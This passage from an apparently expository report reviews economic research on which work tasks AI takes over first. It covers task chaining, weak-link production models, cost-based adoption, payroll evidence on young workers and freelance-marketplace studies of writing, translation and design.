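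*Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, gives a different reason to expect such jumps. Doing one task makes people better at related ones. An analyst who cleans the data may be quicker to see why a forecast looks wrong. Workers therefore keep doing some tasks that could be automated, so that they stay good at the others, and automating the first few tasks in a related group adds little or nothing to output. Automating the rest of the group adds more.

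A chain also has to fit the way a firm divides its jobs. If finding the data is a data engineer's job, the engineer would normally check the data before passing it on, and the chain would have to start after that check. Demirer and colleagues treat job boundaries as fixed in the short run, but in the long run a firm can redraw them by weighing two costs. A broad job requires one person with many skills, and the firm pays for all those skills all the time. Narrow jobs require hand-offs, in which one worker explains to the next what was done and why. For example, professors wipe their own whiteboards, though their time is expensive, because finding someone else in the middle of a lecture would cost more.

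When AI performs a chain of steps, the worker needs only the skill to check the final result, which makes broad jobs cheaper. AI can also write the summaries and notes that make hand-offs easier, which favours narrow jobs. The model does not predict which effect is larger, but it implies that a small firm, where one person carries a project from start to finish, could chain steps sooner than a large firm that divides them among departments.

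### What the usage records show

Demirer and colleagues tested three predictions, and for each they needed to know which steps AI could do, which steps people used it for, and the order of the steps. They used the exposure ratings by Eloundou and colleagues to identify the steps AI could do, and Anthropic's records of how people use Claude to identify the steps people used it for. O\*NET lists the tasks in an occupation but not their order, so they asked GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, to put each occupation's tasks into a plausible sequence.

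They also used the American Productivity & Quality Center's catalogue of business processes, such as procurement and after-sales service, in which people had recorded the steps in the order practitioners perform them. It supplied 13,482 steps in 525 groups. The catalogue has no information about AI, so the researchers matched its steps to the most similar O\*NET tasks and used those tasks' labels. Only 15% of the steps had a close enough match, and the researchers treated the rest as steps that AI could not do and was not used for.

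The first prediction is that steps done by AI occur next to each other. In the O\*NET data, the average run of such steps was 1.45 steps long, longer than in random reorderings of the same tasks. In the business catalogue it was 1.16, against 1.09 in random reorderings. The steps do cluster, but only slightly. An average of 1.45 means that more than half of the O\*NET runs were a single step, which in the model's terms is augmentation without automation.

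The second prediction is that people are more likely to use AI for a step if they also use it for the step before or after. To test this, the researchers compared similar tasks in different occupations. Several occupations prepare technical reports on environmental issues, for example, but in the records, AI does this for atmospheric scientists and not for biologists. AI was 11 percentage points more likely to do a step if it also did the step just before, and the same held for the step just after. Among occupations in the same family, the difference was 5 or 6 points, which is large given that AI did only 13% of all O\*NET tasks. Steps two places away made little difference, as the theory predicts for short chains.

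This result covers any use of AI. When the researchers counted only the tasks that Anthropic's records class as automated, the link was weaker and often indistinguishable from chance. Anthropic's labels describe how a person and Claude divided the work in a conversation, so they do not show whether AI passed its result straight to another step. The study is therefore stronger evidence that AI use spreads to neighbouring steps than that full automation does.

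The third prediction is that a workflow uses less AI when the steps AI could do are scattered. In the business catalogue, when these steps were one standard deviation more scattered, the share of steps done by AI was 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations lower, holding constant the number of steps AI could do. There was no reliable effect in the O\*NET data.

A February 2026 draft had reported an effect there. That draft measured scatter over all exposed tasks, including those that need extra software, but adjusted only for the share of tasks that a chatbot alone could speed up. The measure of scatter falls automatically as more tasks count as exposed, so the draft's result probably reflected exposure as well as arrangement. The revised version uses the same set of tasks for the measure and the adjustment, and the effect disappeared. The effect in the business catalogue kept its sign when the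 researchers changed how close a match they required, but its size varied from 0.11 to 0.63.

### Did the language model create the pattern?

The task sequences are a weak point because GPT-5-mini generated them without observations of people at work. A language model might put similar tasks next to each other. People tend to use AI for similar tasks, so those tasks would then look like chains even if workers did them weeks apart.

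To check the ordering, Demirer and colleagues had the model repeat it with ten differently worded instructions, and the main results hardly changed. They also tested the model on processes whose real order is known. They shuffled the steps of 345 processes from the business catalogue and asked GPT-5-mini to restore the order. It put 70% of neighbouring pairs in the right order, against 50% by chance, and reproduced 24% of the sequences exactly. They repeated the test on computer records of 215,715 real cases, including police fines, emergency care for sepsis and loan applications, and it ordered 79% of all pairs correctly. Many of its mistakes came from cryptic labels. For example, it took "Request Payment" for the start of an expenses claim, though it was almost the last step.

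These tests show that the model can put tasks in order with some accuracy, but, as Demirer and colleagues concede, they don't show that its O\*NET sequences are right. Its answers agreed with one another considerably more than with the practitioners' answers, so repeating the question many times could not remove its errors. The model put three in ten neighbouring pairs in the wrong order, which is a high error rate for a study of neighbouring tasks, though random errors would tend to hide a real pattern rather than create one.

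The clustering in the business catalogue is stronger evidence, since no language model ordered those steps. But the researchers assigned AI use to the steps by similarity of wording, and neighbouring steps often have similar wording. Two adjacent steps that match the same O\*NET task get the same label, which could explain some of the clustering. Demirer and colleagues describe all three results as associations. A stronger test would need firms that rearranged their workflows for reasons unrelated to AI.

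### Weak links and the steps people keep

A task's position in the value chain also affects what happens to the steps that AI leaves to people. The main idea comes from the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model of production, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The model multiplies the quality of each task to get the quality of the product, so one bad task can ruin good work on all the others.

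Suppose a product needs ten tasks, and people do each at a quality of 0.9, where 1 is perfect. The product's quality is the ten task qualities multiplied together, or about 0.35. Improving one task from 0.9 to 0.95 raises the product's quality by about 0.02. If AI does the other nine tasks perfectly, the same improvement raises it by 0.05, about two and a half times as much.

In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) add that workers have a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on the others and do them better. The worker's income can then rise even as AI takes over more of the job. They conclude that when tasks depend on one another, exposure indices, which add up the exposure of separate tasks, overstate how many workers AI will displace.

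The effect of automating some of a job's tasks depends on the job. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans considers a lawyer who no longer has to review routine documents. The lawyer may spend the time on strategy, and a better and cheaper service may bring in more clients. If demand does not grow, the firm needs fewer lawyers. The effect also depends on which tasks are automated. If software takes over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the remaining work is harder and fewer people can do it, so wages can rise while employment falls. If software takes over the most expert part of a job, more people qualify for the rest, and pay can fall. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) raises a further problem, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. Automation leaves people with the hardest tasks but takes away the everyday practice that kept them good at those tasks.

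Under the O-ring argument, automating one task changes the gain from automating the next, so Gans and Goldfarb expect firms to adopt AI for several tasks together, even if AI improves smoothly. In the ten-task example, AI that is slightly worse than a person does the most damage in the last task still done by a person, and AI that is slightly better brings the largest gain there. Firms therefore have good reason to keep a person in that task while AI is worse at it, and to replace that person soon after AI becomes better.

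*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies the same reasoning to whole economies. It models output as a combination of tasks that substitute poorly for one another, called weak links, so unlimited amounts of some tasks bring only limited growth. Suppose AI made tasks that account for 20% of costs free and unlimited, and the elasticity of substitution were 0.5 (a moderate degree of dependence between tasks). Output would rise by 25% if the other tasks didn't change, or by about 56% if the workers who had done the automated tasks moved to the others, before the tasks that people still do prevented further growth.

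In the January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti's simulation puts output only 4% higher in 2040, and 19% higher in 2060, than it would have been without the acceleration from automation. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues more generally that large gains will not come until AI has taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

The numbers are much less certain than the principle. Jones and Tonetti labelled the January figures "very preliminary". They had asked ChatGPT to estimate how much of each sector's work machines had taken over, and called this the weakest part of their results. By March they had cut one of their main historical estimates, of how much faster productivity grows for machines than for people, from at least 5 percentage points a year to at least 3.

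In the blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to come earlier than Jones does, and so predicts economic growth of at least 30% by 2040, against 13% in the fastest scenario that Jones considers. They disagree mainly about how soon AI will do the last tasks. If AI can do them soon, weak links will delay the gains only briefly. That possibility is hard to dismiss because AI has moved so quickly from short coding problems to week-long projects, though few of those projects include the physical and social work that AI might automate last.

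### Do intermediate steps go first?

People often simplify the effect of position to a rule that AI takes over intermediate goods before final ones. An intermediate good is something a later step uses up, such as an internal draft, a data table or a rough storyboard for a film. A plausible reason for the rule is that whoever does the next step will look at the draft anyway and can correct it, so the firm doesn't have to pay for a separate check.

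In the chaining model, automated steps always come before a step that a person checks, but Demirer and colleagues define a chain that way, so the order isn't evidence for the rule. Their tests measure whether the steps done by AI are adjacent and how scattered they are. None of the studies discussed here, including theirs, measured how close a step is to the finished product.

Some evidence goes against the rule. In the data scientist example, a person still defines the question, which is the step furthest from the finished product. In software, AI writes much of the code, but people decide what to build at the start and approve the changes at the end. The start of a project is also risky, because a wrong decision there spoils everything that follows. In these cases, AI takes over the middle of the sequence while people keep both ends. This pattern comes from one field and one illustration,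 so it might not hold elsewhere.

### Do steps far from the customer go first?

Another common rule is that AI takes over back-office steps before steps that face the customer or carry liability (legal or financial responsibility for mistakes). However, customer contact and liability do not always occur together. An engineer's calculation of the load on a bridge involves little contact with the public but a lot of liability, while a shop's chatbot that gives the opening hours talks directly to customers and carries very little.

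The chaining model shows why liability should matter, once it allows for checks that miss errors. In the three-step worked example, if the person checking misses one in every 20 faulty results, about 5% of the results that pass the check at the end of the full chain would be faulty. If a person did the middle step without error and checked AI's work on each of the others, the figure would be about 1%. The full chain still saves about 8 minutes each time, but it is worth using only if a faulty result does less harm than losing about three and a half hours of someone's time. That is probably true of an internal sales summary. A mistake in a prescription or a court filing could do far more harm, so the firm should pay for the extra checks.

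There is therefore a clear reason for liability to delay automation, although this calculation is an illustration and the studies above do not measure the delay. There is much less evidence that a task's distance from the customer affects the order. Companies were quick to adopt chatbots that talk to customers directly, with human agents taking over difficult cases. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) lists seven ways in which AI changes jobs, including "quality-driven reversion", where firms roll back or redesign automation because quality, customer experience or reliability has fallen too low. This suggests that automation of customer-facing work may be harder to sustain, but firms must have automated the work before they could reverse it. The list also includes cases where firms automate safety-critical work to protect the people doing it, even when saving money is not the main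 reason, so the danger of a task can bring automation forward.

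## Why a task that AI can do may stay with people

An employer with a capable model might keep paying a person for several reasons, including liability. According to OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), even in the occupations most open to automation, such as data entry and telemarketing, employers still have to redesign workflows, connect AI to existing systems, manage errors and regulatory risks, and find out whether AI is cheaper than their staff. These obstacles differ between occupations, so they can change the order of automation as well as delay it.

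### Cost against wage

In the economic model of Farboodi and colleagues, a firm can switch to AI even when the worker is faster. A firm may also keep a worker on a task that AI does faster. Both follow from comparative advantage, which depends on the cost of the result, not on speed.

Suppose a clerk and a solicitor at different firms write the same kind of routine letter at the same speed. An AI system writes these letters twice as fast and costs $48 an hour to run, including the software, its connection to the firm's files and the time of the person who checks the letters.

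| Who writes the letter | Cost per hour | Letters per hour | Cost per letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | $20 | 4 | $5 |
| Solicitor | $60 | 4 | $15 |
| AI | $48 | 8 | $6 |

The solicitor's firm should give the letters to AI, and the clerk's firm should leave them with the clerk. An exposure rating would be the same for both, because it measures only how much time AI could save. The choice also depends on how fast the person works, as well as on their pay. A solicitor who wrote 12 letters an hour would cost $5 a letter and would keep the task.

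*Beyond Exposure* (Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues, 2026) turns this reasoning into an index. It uses DiWaBe, a representative survey of German employees, together with information about the workers and their workplaces. The paper found only a weak relationship between workers' own reports of AI use and prominent exposure measures.

One index combines three estimates for each task: how productive workers are relative to their pay, how productive AI is, and how much it costs to use AI. The estimate of AI's productivity comes from existing exposure ratings. The cost of using AI is harder to observe, so it is inferred from how much workers use AI. If they rarely use it for a task that AI does well and that is expensive for people to do, the cost of using AI there must be high. Across occupations, the index accounts for almost 60% of the variation in AI use, compared with 14% for exposure alone.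 The two measures give substantially different results for about 30% of workers.

Some of that improvement is built in, because the index's cost estimates come from the same kind of behaviour it is meant to explain. These estimates also reflect anything else that discourages people from using AI, such as legal restrictions or distrust. The result is therefore strong evidence that exposure omits a large factor, but weaker evidence that this factor is money. Predicting AI use in another country or a later year would be a harder test of the index. The survey also measures adoption rather than automation.

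### Errors, law and customers

Mistakes add to the average cost of AI's work. If one AI letter in 20 contains an error that a person would not have made, and each error costs the firm $200, the average cost of an AI letter rises from $6 to $16, and the solicitor keeps the task.

Some laws require a person to do part of a job even when AI could do it. Alex Martin Richmond (2026), in *The AI jobs transition framework*, a report for OpenAI, gives the example of court reporters, who produce the official transcripts of legal proceedings. They rank in the top five on some measures of exposure to AI, but most jurisdictions require a person to certify each transcript. Even free, perfect transcription software would leave that step to a person. OpenAI's *Mapping Europe’s AI Workforce Opportunity* points out that licensing rules differ between countries, so the order in which tasks are automated may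 also differ. Richmond notes that a firm may need fewer lawyers even if a lawyer must still take responsibility for every case, so such rules protect the role more than the number of people in it.

Customers may also want to deal with a person. Richmond thinks that AI may already be able to do nearly all the tasks of a remote customer service representative, but that many people still prefer to talk to another person. It is unclear how long that preference will protect the work, because it can change much faster than a licensing law and a company may decide to ignore it.

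### How far use follows exposure

The broadest European evidence comes from interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 countries, mostly in the first half of 2024. Henseke (2026), in *From Exposure to Adoption*, found that 12% of them used generative AI at work, ranging from under 3% to about a quarter across countries. Those usage rates are out of date, but the pattern of who used it is still informative.

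Henseke found that an occupation's exposure strongly predicted use. This is consistent with the German result, because exposure can reliably raise the chance that someone uses AI and still leave most of the differences between occupations unexplained. The link between exposure and use was stronger for people with degrees, for those whose work involved abstract reasoning, and for those with a say in workplace decisions. Workplace size made no difference, and neither did how routine the tasks were. Women used AI less than men, and the gap was concentrated in the most exposed occupations.

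Lack of training seems to be part of the reason people still do tasks that AI can do. In a Danish survey of 11 occupations exposed to AI, which Henseke reviews, non-users most often said they didn't use it because they needed training. The share of women in the survey who had used generative AI for work was 16 percentage points below the share of men, and the gap remained between colleagues in the same workplace with similar tasks.

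How well exposure predicts AI use also depends on how exposure is measured. Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues (2026), in *Who Adopts AI?*, linked surveys of Danish firms to official records of their employees. They found that ratings based on AI's test results predicted adoption better than ratings based on patents or those designed for LLMs. Using American data, Dominski and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, found that reported use ranged from 5% to 87% across 143 occupations and was higher in more exposed ones. The increase in exposure since pre-generative AI predicted use better than the level of exposure did. Imperfect ratings may therefore explain part of the weak German link, and cost may explain less of it than the new index suggests.

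Even where people use AI, their jobs may not change much. Henseke compared similar occupations in countries with more and less AI use, and found no detectable effect on whether workers reported losing or gaining tasks. He also cites an experiment in which access to Microsoft's office Copilot cut the time people spent on email but changed neither the number nor the mix of their tasks. This evidence comes from early use of weak tools, mostly by people who had started using them on their own.

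### Rewriting the job

Replacing a worker is harder when the tasks in a job belong together. The economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu argue that the tasks in most jobs do, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026). To benefit from automating only some of a job's tasks, the employer has to decide what the worker will do with the time saved.

Moving a task to AI often costs money. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) found that AI raised output per worker in European firms without replacing labour in the short run. The gains went mostly to medium and large firms, and depended on firms also spending on software, data and training.

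Job advertisements give some idea of how employers adjust to generative AI. For *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, Wang, Wei and Wang (2026) sampled 9.4 million American advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025. An LLM listed the tasks in each one and judged whether generative AI could substantially cut the time they take. Each vacancy therefore has its own exposure score, and two advertisements for the same occupation can score differently.

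Wang and colleagues then separated two ways average exposure can fall. Suppose employers advertise for 50 copywriters, whose tasks are 80% exposed, and 50 event staff, whose tasks are 20% exposed, so average exposure is 50%. If employers switch to 40 copywriters and 60 event staff, the average drops to 44% because hiring has shifted toward the less exposed job. If they keep 50 of each but give the copywriters more client visits, and the copywriters' exposure falls to 70%, the average drops to 45% because the copywriters' job has changed.

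From the third quarter of 2023, shifts in hiring accounted for 52% of the fall in average exposure to AI, and rewritten jobs accounted for 39.5%. The rest came from the two changes happening together. Shifts in hiring accounted for 70.8% of the adjustment in senior jobs, while junior jobs changed in both ways.

Counting vacancies by occupation would therefore miss nearly two-fifths of the adjustment. But the results don't show that AI caused all of it. Average exposure had stopped rising by early 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, and it partly recovered after 2023. Employers can also rewrite a job advertisement without changing the work.

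### Do the most exposed jobs shrink first?

If AI's capability determined which jobs were lost first, employment would fall first in the occupations most exposed to AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tests this with payroll records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. The paper's August 2026 update follows the same firms each month from January 2021 to June 2026, with a sample of 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure, using GPT-4's β ratings from the study by Eloundou and colleagues.

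Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in these firms grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed group. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, it fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in the data to July 2025.

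Even among young workers, jobs did not shrink steadily as exposure to AI rose. In a sample of firms followed since 2018, the second and third of five exposure groups did about as well as the least exposed group, while the fourth did 15 percentage points worse and the fifth 18 points worse. This looks more like a threshold than a steady decline. Among workers aged 41 to 49, the fourth group grew about 7 points more than the least exposed.

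The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because young workers in exposed occupations left or lost their jobs more often than before. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records to measure how much of the AI use in each occupation was automated. Young workers' employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in automated use, but the researchers found no such decline for use that assisted a worker. Anthropic's labels for automated use are only a rough guide, but errors in them would not obviously produce a decline that fades with age.

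Several other explanations could account for some of the gap:

- **Interest rates.** Google economists blamed the rise in interest rates, as Fortune (2026) reports. Adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates hardly changed the 18-point gap between the most and least exposed groups.
- **Remote work.** Firms may be less willing to train beginners who work from home. The gap was still 15 points after an adjustment for remote work, though a study based on online professional profiles found that remote work explained much more.
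- **The pandemic boom.** Exposed occupations had done unusually well in 2020. Their relative position has since fallen by about 30 points, and roughly 13 of those points only reversed the earlier gain.
- **Education.** Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halved the gap to 9 points. The pandemic may have left recent graduates less well prepared, or AI may be good at exactly what universities teach.

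Education is the hardest of these to dismiss because the payroll data can't separate the two accounts of it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that entry-level jobs grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, which is written down and can be taught formally. This is roughly what we would expect if data availability predicts automation. But they measured codified knowledge partly by the education a job requires, and the link was no longer statistically significant once they adjusted for the share of graduates.

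The gap may also be this large only among ADP's customers, which tend to be large firms. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, where it could have been chance. The two sources showed similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points, but very different results in education, health and public administration. The evidence for a real decline is therefore strongest in the office industries, though how much of it AI caused is still unknown.

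Results from other countries are weaker. In France, the Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026) reports that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but total headcount has not discernibly fallen. This resembles the American pattern of reduced hiring. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure, which points to a general slowdown. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compared industries in Europe and the United States and found no clear evidence that employment had changed differently in those using more AI.

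### Which tasks lose pay

In *Unbundling jobs*, a joint project of ADP and Stanford, Richardson and Wang (2026) tried to estimate what employers pay for individual tasks rather than whole occupations. They matched job advertisements to payroll records for about 7,000 workers in selected IT jobs at more than 600 employers, from 2019 to 2025. They then compared pay according to which of 25 activities each job involved, adjusting for age, gender, year and employer.

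Five activities were worth less in 2023–2025 than in 2019–2022: diagnosing system problems, developing models of systems or products, documenting technical designs, setting up computer systems, and explaining the technical details of products. Documentation fits the predictors well, because plenty of examples exist and the engineer can supply the facts. Diagnosis fits less well, because it often involves live systems, where decisions are hard to check.

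A task can also lose value but remain well paid. Over the whole period, developing models and explaining technical details were still associated with higher pay. Richardson and Wang call the work an early proof of concept, and it covers one field that was also coming out of a hiring boom. Even so, the method comes closer than employment counts to showing when employers stop paying for a task.

### Whether AI removes the expert tasks

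When a task loses value and drops out of a job, the effect on that job depends partly on how much expertise the task required. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) tested this on American occupations. In their model, each worker must be able to do everything that remains in the job, so losing easy tasks raises pay and lowers employment, while losing expert tasks lowers pay and raises employment.

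Computers took over routine tasks in two American occupations but left people with different kinds of work. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving. Stock and inventory clerks lost the more skilled part of their work, such as checking stock against specifications, and kept the counting and shelving.

| Occupation | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
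|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Pay in the table is adjusted for inflation. An exposure index would have given the two occupations similar scores, but their employment moved in opposite directions.

Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. They compared official task descriptions from 1977 with recent ones to see which tasks had disappeared. They rated each task's expertise by its vocabulary, assuming that rare words from one specialist field signal specialist work. The number of tasks had a separate effect. Occupations that lost tasks tended to shrink, but their pay did not fall.

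Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may also have declined because businesses need only so much bookkeeping, however cheap it becomes. The model also assumes that people keep the remaining tasks, which would no longer be true if AI went on to do the problem-solving.

The theory only partly fits the American payroll results. If AI had mostly taken the simpler work that firms used to give beginners, there should be fewer entry-level jobs and higher pay for the people who still get them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found fewer jobs but little difference in base pay. They suggest that opposing effects may have cancelled each other out, or that pay is slow to adjust. Their data also leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed jobs.

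### OpenAI's questions beyond exposure

Richmond's framework, which OpenAI published in April 2026 with a foreword by its chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, tries to combine several of these considerations. It concludes that many highly exposed jobs will be redesigned or expanded before anyone automates them. OpenAI has a commercial interest in that conclusion, though that doesn't make it wrong.

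The framework starts with exposure, then factors in whether the job needs a person for legal, relational or physical reasons and whether lower prices would bring in enough extra business to keep the workers employed. The extra business depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the amount people buy for each 1% rise in price. Suppose AI cuts both the price of a service and the labour needed per unit by 10%. With an elasticity of −0.8, Richmond's estimate for home health aides, people buy 8% more and employment falls by about 3% (1.08 × 0.9 = 0.97). With an elasticity of −1.5, people buy 15% more and employment rises by about 3.5%.

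Richmond sorted 921 occupations into four groups and compared them with work-related use of ChatGPT and official unemployment figures.

| Group | Share of jobs | Task time AI could affect | Task time reflected in ChatGPT use | Unemployment, early 2024 to early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher automation risk | 18% | 90.0% | 23.8% | 3.3% to 3.6% |
| Likely to reorganise | 24% | 67.1% | 14.9% | 2.9% to 3.2% |
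| Could grow with AI | 12% | 72.4% | 22.7% | 3.5% to 3.8% |
| Less immediate change | 46% | 27.4% | 6.4% | 4.5% to 5.1% |

The questions are sensible, but the answers are weakly supported. OpenAI's models estimated both the need for a person and the elasticities, and Richmond describes the elasticities as the least directly observed part of the framework. The sorting of jobs is also uncertain. For example, Richmond rates demand for software developers' work among the most responsive to price, which should put them in the group that could grow, but OpenAI's summary of the framework lists them as a job that will reorganise.

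ChatGPT use separates the groups less clearly than Richmond suggests. It is almost as common in the jobs that could grow as in those at higher risk, although the framework implies opposite outcomes for them. Richmond also warns that the categories are not forecasts of job losses and that the framework simplifies how tasks fit together within a job.

Unemployment rose most in the group with the least expected change. However, this comparison would miss much of the effect that Brynjolfsson and colleagues report, because Richmond grouped unemployed people by their most recent occupation. Graduates who have never been hired would not count towards any of the four groups.

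## Evidence from writing, translation, illustration and other creative production

When clients stop paying for a task, the change shows up on freelance marketplaces such as Upwork sooner than in national statistics. Clients there buy one piece of work at a time, such as a logo, a product description or a translated contract, and can stop buying without laying anyone off. Employment contracts change more slowly, so conventional statistics may miss the early effects of AI, according to Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* Much freelance work is also creative, and most of the good evidence about writers, translators and illustrators comes from these marketplaces.

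All three predictors suggest that AI should take over much creative work early, contrary to an older forecast that such work would be safe. The web holds enormous archives of articles, captioned pictures and texts with their translations. Most commissions are short, and the client's brief supplies most of what the worker needs. A project usually runs from brief to concept, draft, finished asset, edit and release, and AI can do several of the middle steps in a row while the client looks only at the result. Verifiability suggests the opposite, because no program can confirm that an illustration is good. Since the three predictors agree about creative work in general, comparing different kinds of creative work is the only way to distinguish between them.

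### Orders before and after ChatGPT

The main studies use the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a natural experiment, an outside event that affects some people and leaves others largely unaffected. Researchers compare the change in orders for exposed work, such as writing, with the change for work ChatGPT could hardly do. Suppose weekly orders for articles fall from 1,000 to 700 while orders for video editing fall from 500 to 450. Video editing fell by 10%, so articles might have fallen to 900 without ChatGPT, and the estimated effect is the drop from 900 to 700, or 22%. The method assumes that orders for both kinds of work would otherwise have changed at the same rate. Researchers can't test that directly, but they can check whether the two moved together before the release.

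Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, followed about 80,000 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023. They compared those offering writing, proofreading and copy-editing with those in less affected occupations. After ChatGPT's release, the writers got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less. The 2% looks small partly because the average freelancer starts a job only once every two or three months, so in most months a freelancer starts none. A writer's chance of starting any job in a given month fell by 1.2 percentage points, about a tenth of its earlier level.

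Hui and colleagues repeated the analysis for designers, image editors and artists, starting from OpenAI's release of the image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022. Midjourney, a rival, followed in July. Jobs fell by 2.1% and earnings by 5.2%. A chance slump in one trade is unlikely to explain the results, because two groups of workers had almost the same losses after releases months apart. The true losses may be larger, because the data included only freelancers whose accounts still existed in April 2023.

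Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, measured client demand rather than worker outcomes, using 1.39 million job posts from July 2021 to July 2023 on a large, unnamed platform. An algorithm grouped the posts by the skills that clients listed together. Posts for writing, software and engineering fell 21% more than posts for "manual-intensive" work. Writing fell most, by 30%. The drop tended to be larger in fields that people had searched for more often on Google together with ChatGPT.

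That study's comparison group, "manual-intensive" work, is questionable because it consists of data entry, video services and audio services, and data entry is among the occupations most exposed to AI on Anthropic's list. Data entry posts also declined after ChatGPT appeared. If AI was already taking some of that work, the loss in writing was larger than the estimated 30%.

Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, divided more than 3 million job posts published up to September 2023 into 116 much narrower groups. They and GPT-4o sorted the groups by what the models of November 2022 could do. In 12 "substitutable" groups, a non-expert using a language model could match the quality of an expert's work. In 59 "complementary" groups, the work still needed an expert, but a model could at least halve the expert's time. The other 45 counted as unaffected.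 Posts for substitutable work fell 24% relative to the unaffected groups, while posts for complementary work showed no clear overall change.

Part of the 24% relative decline comes from 17% growth in the unaffected groups. Teutloff and colleagues estimate that substitutable posts themselves fell by 7%, but they added the two percentages. Multiplying the effects gives a fall of about 11%.

| Kind of freelance work | Change in posts relative to the comparison group | Study |
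|---|---|---|
| "About Us" pages | −59% | Teutloff and colleagues |
| Property writing | −52% | Teutloff and colleagues |
| All writing | −30% | Demirci and colleagues |
| Translation, Western European languages | −23% | Teutloff and colleagues |
| Software, apps and websites | −21% | Demirci and colleagues |
| Blog writing | −20% | Teutloff and colleagues |
| Graphic design | −18% | Demirci and colleagues |
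| 3D modelling | −16% | Demirci and colleagues |
| Building AI chatbots | +179% | Teutloff and colleagues |

Figures for single narrow groups are less reliable than the averages, and Teutloff and colleagues advise readers to trust mainly the largest rises and falls.

The studies disagree about programmers. *AI and Jobs* (2023), which compared freelance translators with web developers, found that translators lost work and earnings after ChatGPT while web developers gained both. Clients may have posted fewer programming jobs while the remaining developers each did more of them. *AI and Jobs* proposes that better AI helps freelancers until it reaches an "inflection point" and harms them after that. On this theory, translation, but not web development, had passed that point by 2023. Models have since become much better at coding, so the gain for web developers is a poor guide to 2026.

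### Company pages before novels

The blandest writing, such as "About Us" pages, lost the most orders. These pages are a few hundred words built from facts the client already knows, and the client can quickly tell when one is finished. Orders for fiction writing, editing and explainer video scripts did not decline significantly in Teutloff and colleagues' data. Data availability can't explain this difference, because there is also a vast archive of novels and short stories. Bounded reasoning explains it better, because a story's many parts depend on one another and a brief doesn't settle what should happen in it.

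Demand also fell most clearly for short jobs. Posts for substitutable work fell by about 25% where clients expected the job to take up to three weeks. The estimated declines for longer jobs shrink steadily, from 13% for three to nine weeks to 6% for 18 weeks to a year, and none of them is clearly different from zero. The expected length is the client's guess, and a year-long contract may consist of many small pieces of work for one trusted writer. Even so, this is the best evidence from creative work that clients stopped paying for short, self-contained assignments first.

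In translation, data availability explains more of the pattern. Demand fell more for Western European languages than for less common ones such as Arabic and Hebrew, and models have long done better in languages with plenty of text. But posts for Spanish localisation and translation held up, even though Spanish is one of the best-documented languages. Localisation means adapting a product to a particular market, including its humour, units and customs, so translators need to know a good deal that isn't in the source text.

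### A good record gave little protection

Hui and colleagues measured freelancers' strength in several ways, including past earnings, number of past jobs, success rate, hourly rate and Upwork's "Top Rated" badge. Stronger freelancers did not lose less on any of these measures. If anything, they lost more, though many of these estimates could be due to chance. One possible reason is that they charged higher prices and did not lower them much, while cheaper competitors may have used AI to catch up in quality.

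Teutloff and colleagues found that demand for substitutable work fell by a similar amount at every experience level clients asked for. In complementary work, posts seeking beginners fell by about 15%, while posts seeking intermediate or veteran freelancers hardly changed. Experience seems to protect freelancers mainly where the job still needs an expert. The pattern in complementary work is closer to the one in American payrolls, where employment fell among young workers in exposed occupations.

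Competition for the remaining work also grew. Teutloff and colleagues found that applicants per substitutable post rose by about a fifth, almost entirely because there were fewer posts. Manav Raj, Shun Yiu and Robert Seamans studied 312,143 freelancers and found that many newcomers also entered the market after ChatGPT's release, according to a summary by Knowledge at Wharton.

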